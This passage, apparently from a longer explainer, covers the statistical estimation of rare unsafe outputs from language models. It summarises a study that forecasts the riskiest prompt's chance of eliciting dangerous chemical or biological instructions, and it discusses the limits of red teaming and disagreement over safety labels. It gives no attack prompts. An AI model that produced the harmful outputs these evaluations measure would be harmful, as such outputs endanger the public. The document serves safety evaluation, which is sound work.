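In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, an Anthropic-led study, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small set of prompts to predict how likely the riskiest prompt in a larger set was to produce a harmful output. They measured this chance for each prompt in the small set, took the ten highest values and fitted a line to them. The line is based on a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. If p is the chance for the riskiest 1 in n prompts, then −ln(p) should shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

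Suppose −ln(p) is 12 for the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts and 9 for the riskiest 1 in 1,000, a fall of a quarter. The pattern then continues:

| Riskiest prompt in | −ln(p) | Chance of a harmful output |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.06 | 0.6% |

The researchers tested the method on model-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000. Some errors were much larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method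 that fitted a curve to all the requests.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but doesn't count other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest risk would exceed 50%. It did worse at choosing which of two models would find the riskiest prompt for a given budget, where it was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice.

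Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts for sets more than 1,000 times larger than the original, or cases where users' prompts change after release. They note that attackers may adapt to a new model. Ten prompts are also very few for fitting a line, so another sample could give a noticeably different forecast.

Red teaming doesn't replace these methods. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. Researchers are still developing alternatives. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often prompts from a stated distribution make a model consume extreme amounts of resources, and tested 12 models, including two frontier ones. Such an estimate applies only to the assumed distribution of prompts. To turn it into a rate in traffic, the team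 behind the invented chatbot would also need to know how common those prompts are. If 0.5% of conversations mention stopping a medicine and 2% of the replies in those conversations are unsafe, those replies contribute 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate of 0.1%.

### What the rate means when "unsafe" is contested

The Rogan-Gladen formula requires treating one group's labels as the truth. In DICES, the company's experts marked 50% of the conversations unsafe, while the crowd's majority vote marked 24%. A team's corrected rate will be near 50% if it measures its AI rater's errors against the experts' labels, and near 24% if it uses the crowd's. Either way, the corrected rate estimates how often the chosen group would have marked conversations unsafe if it had read them all.

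Correcting for the language model's errors can also remove contested items from the count. Pinterest's experts usually find that the model's false positives are close to the policy line and rarely plainly harmless. Dobi and colleagues still count these as errors because the metric has to follow the written policy. This is right for measuring violations, but users may well object to the posts left out of the count.

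The invented chatbot's team could publish both the 0.1% rate under its current policy and the rate it would get if evasive replies also counted as unsafe, perhaps 0.3%. A larger sample would make both figures more precise but would not narrow the gap between them, which comes from a choice about what the chatbot should do.
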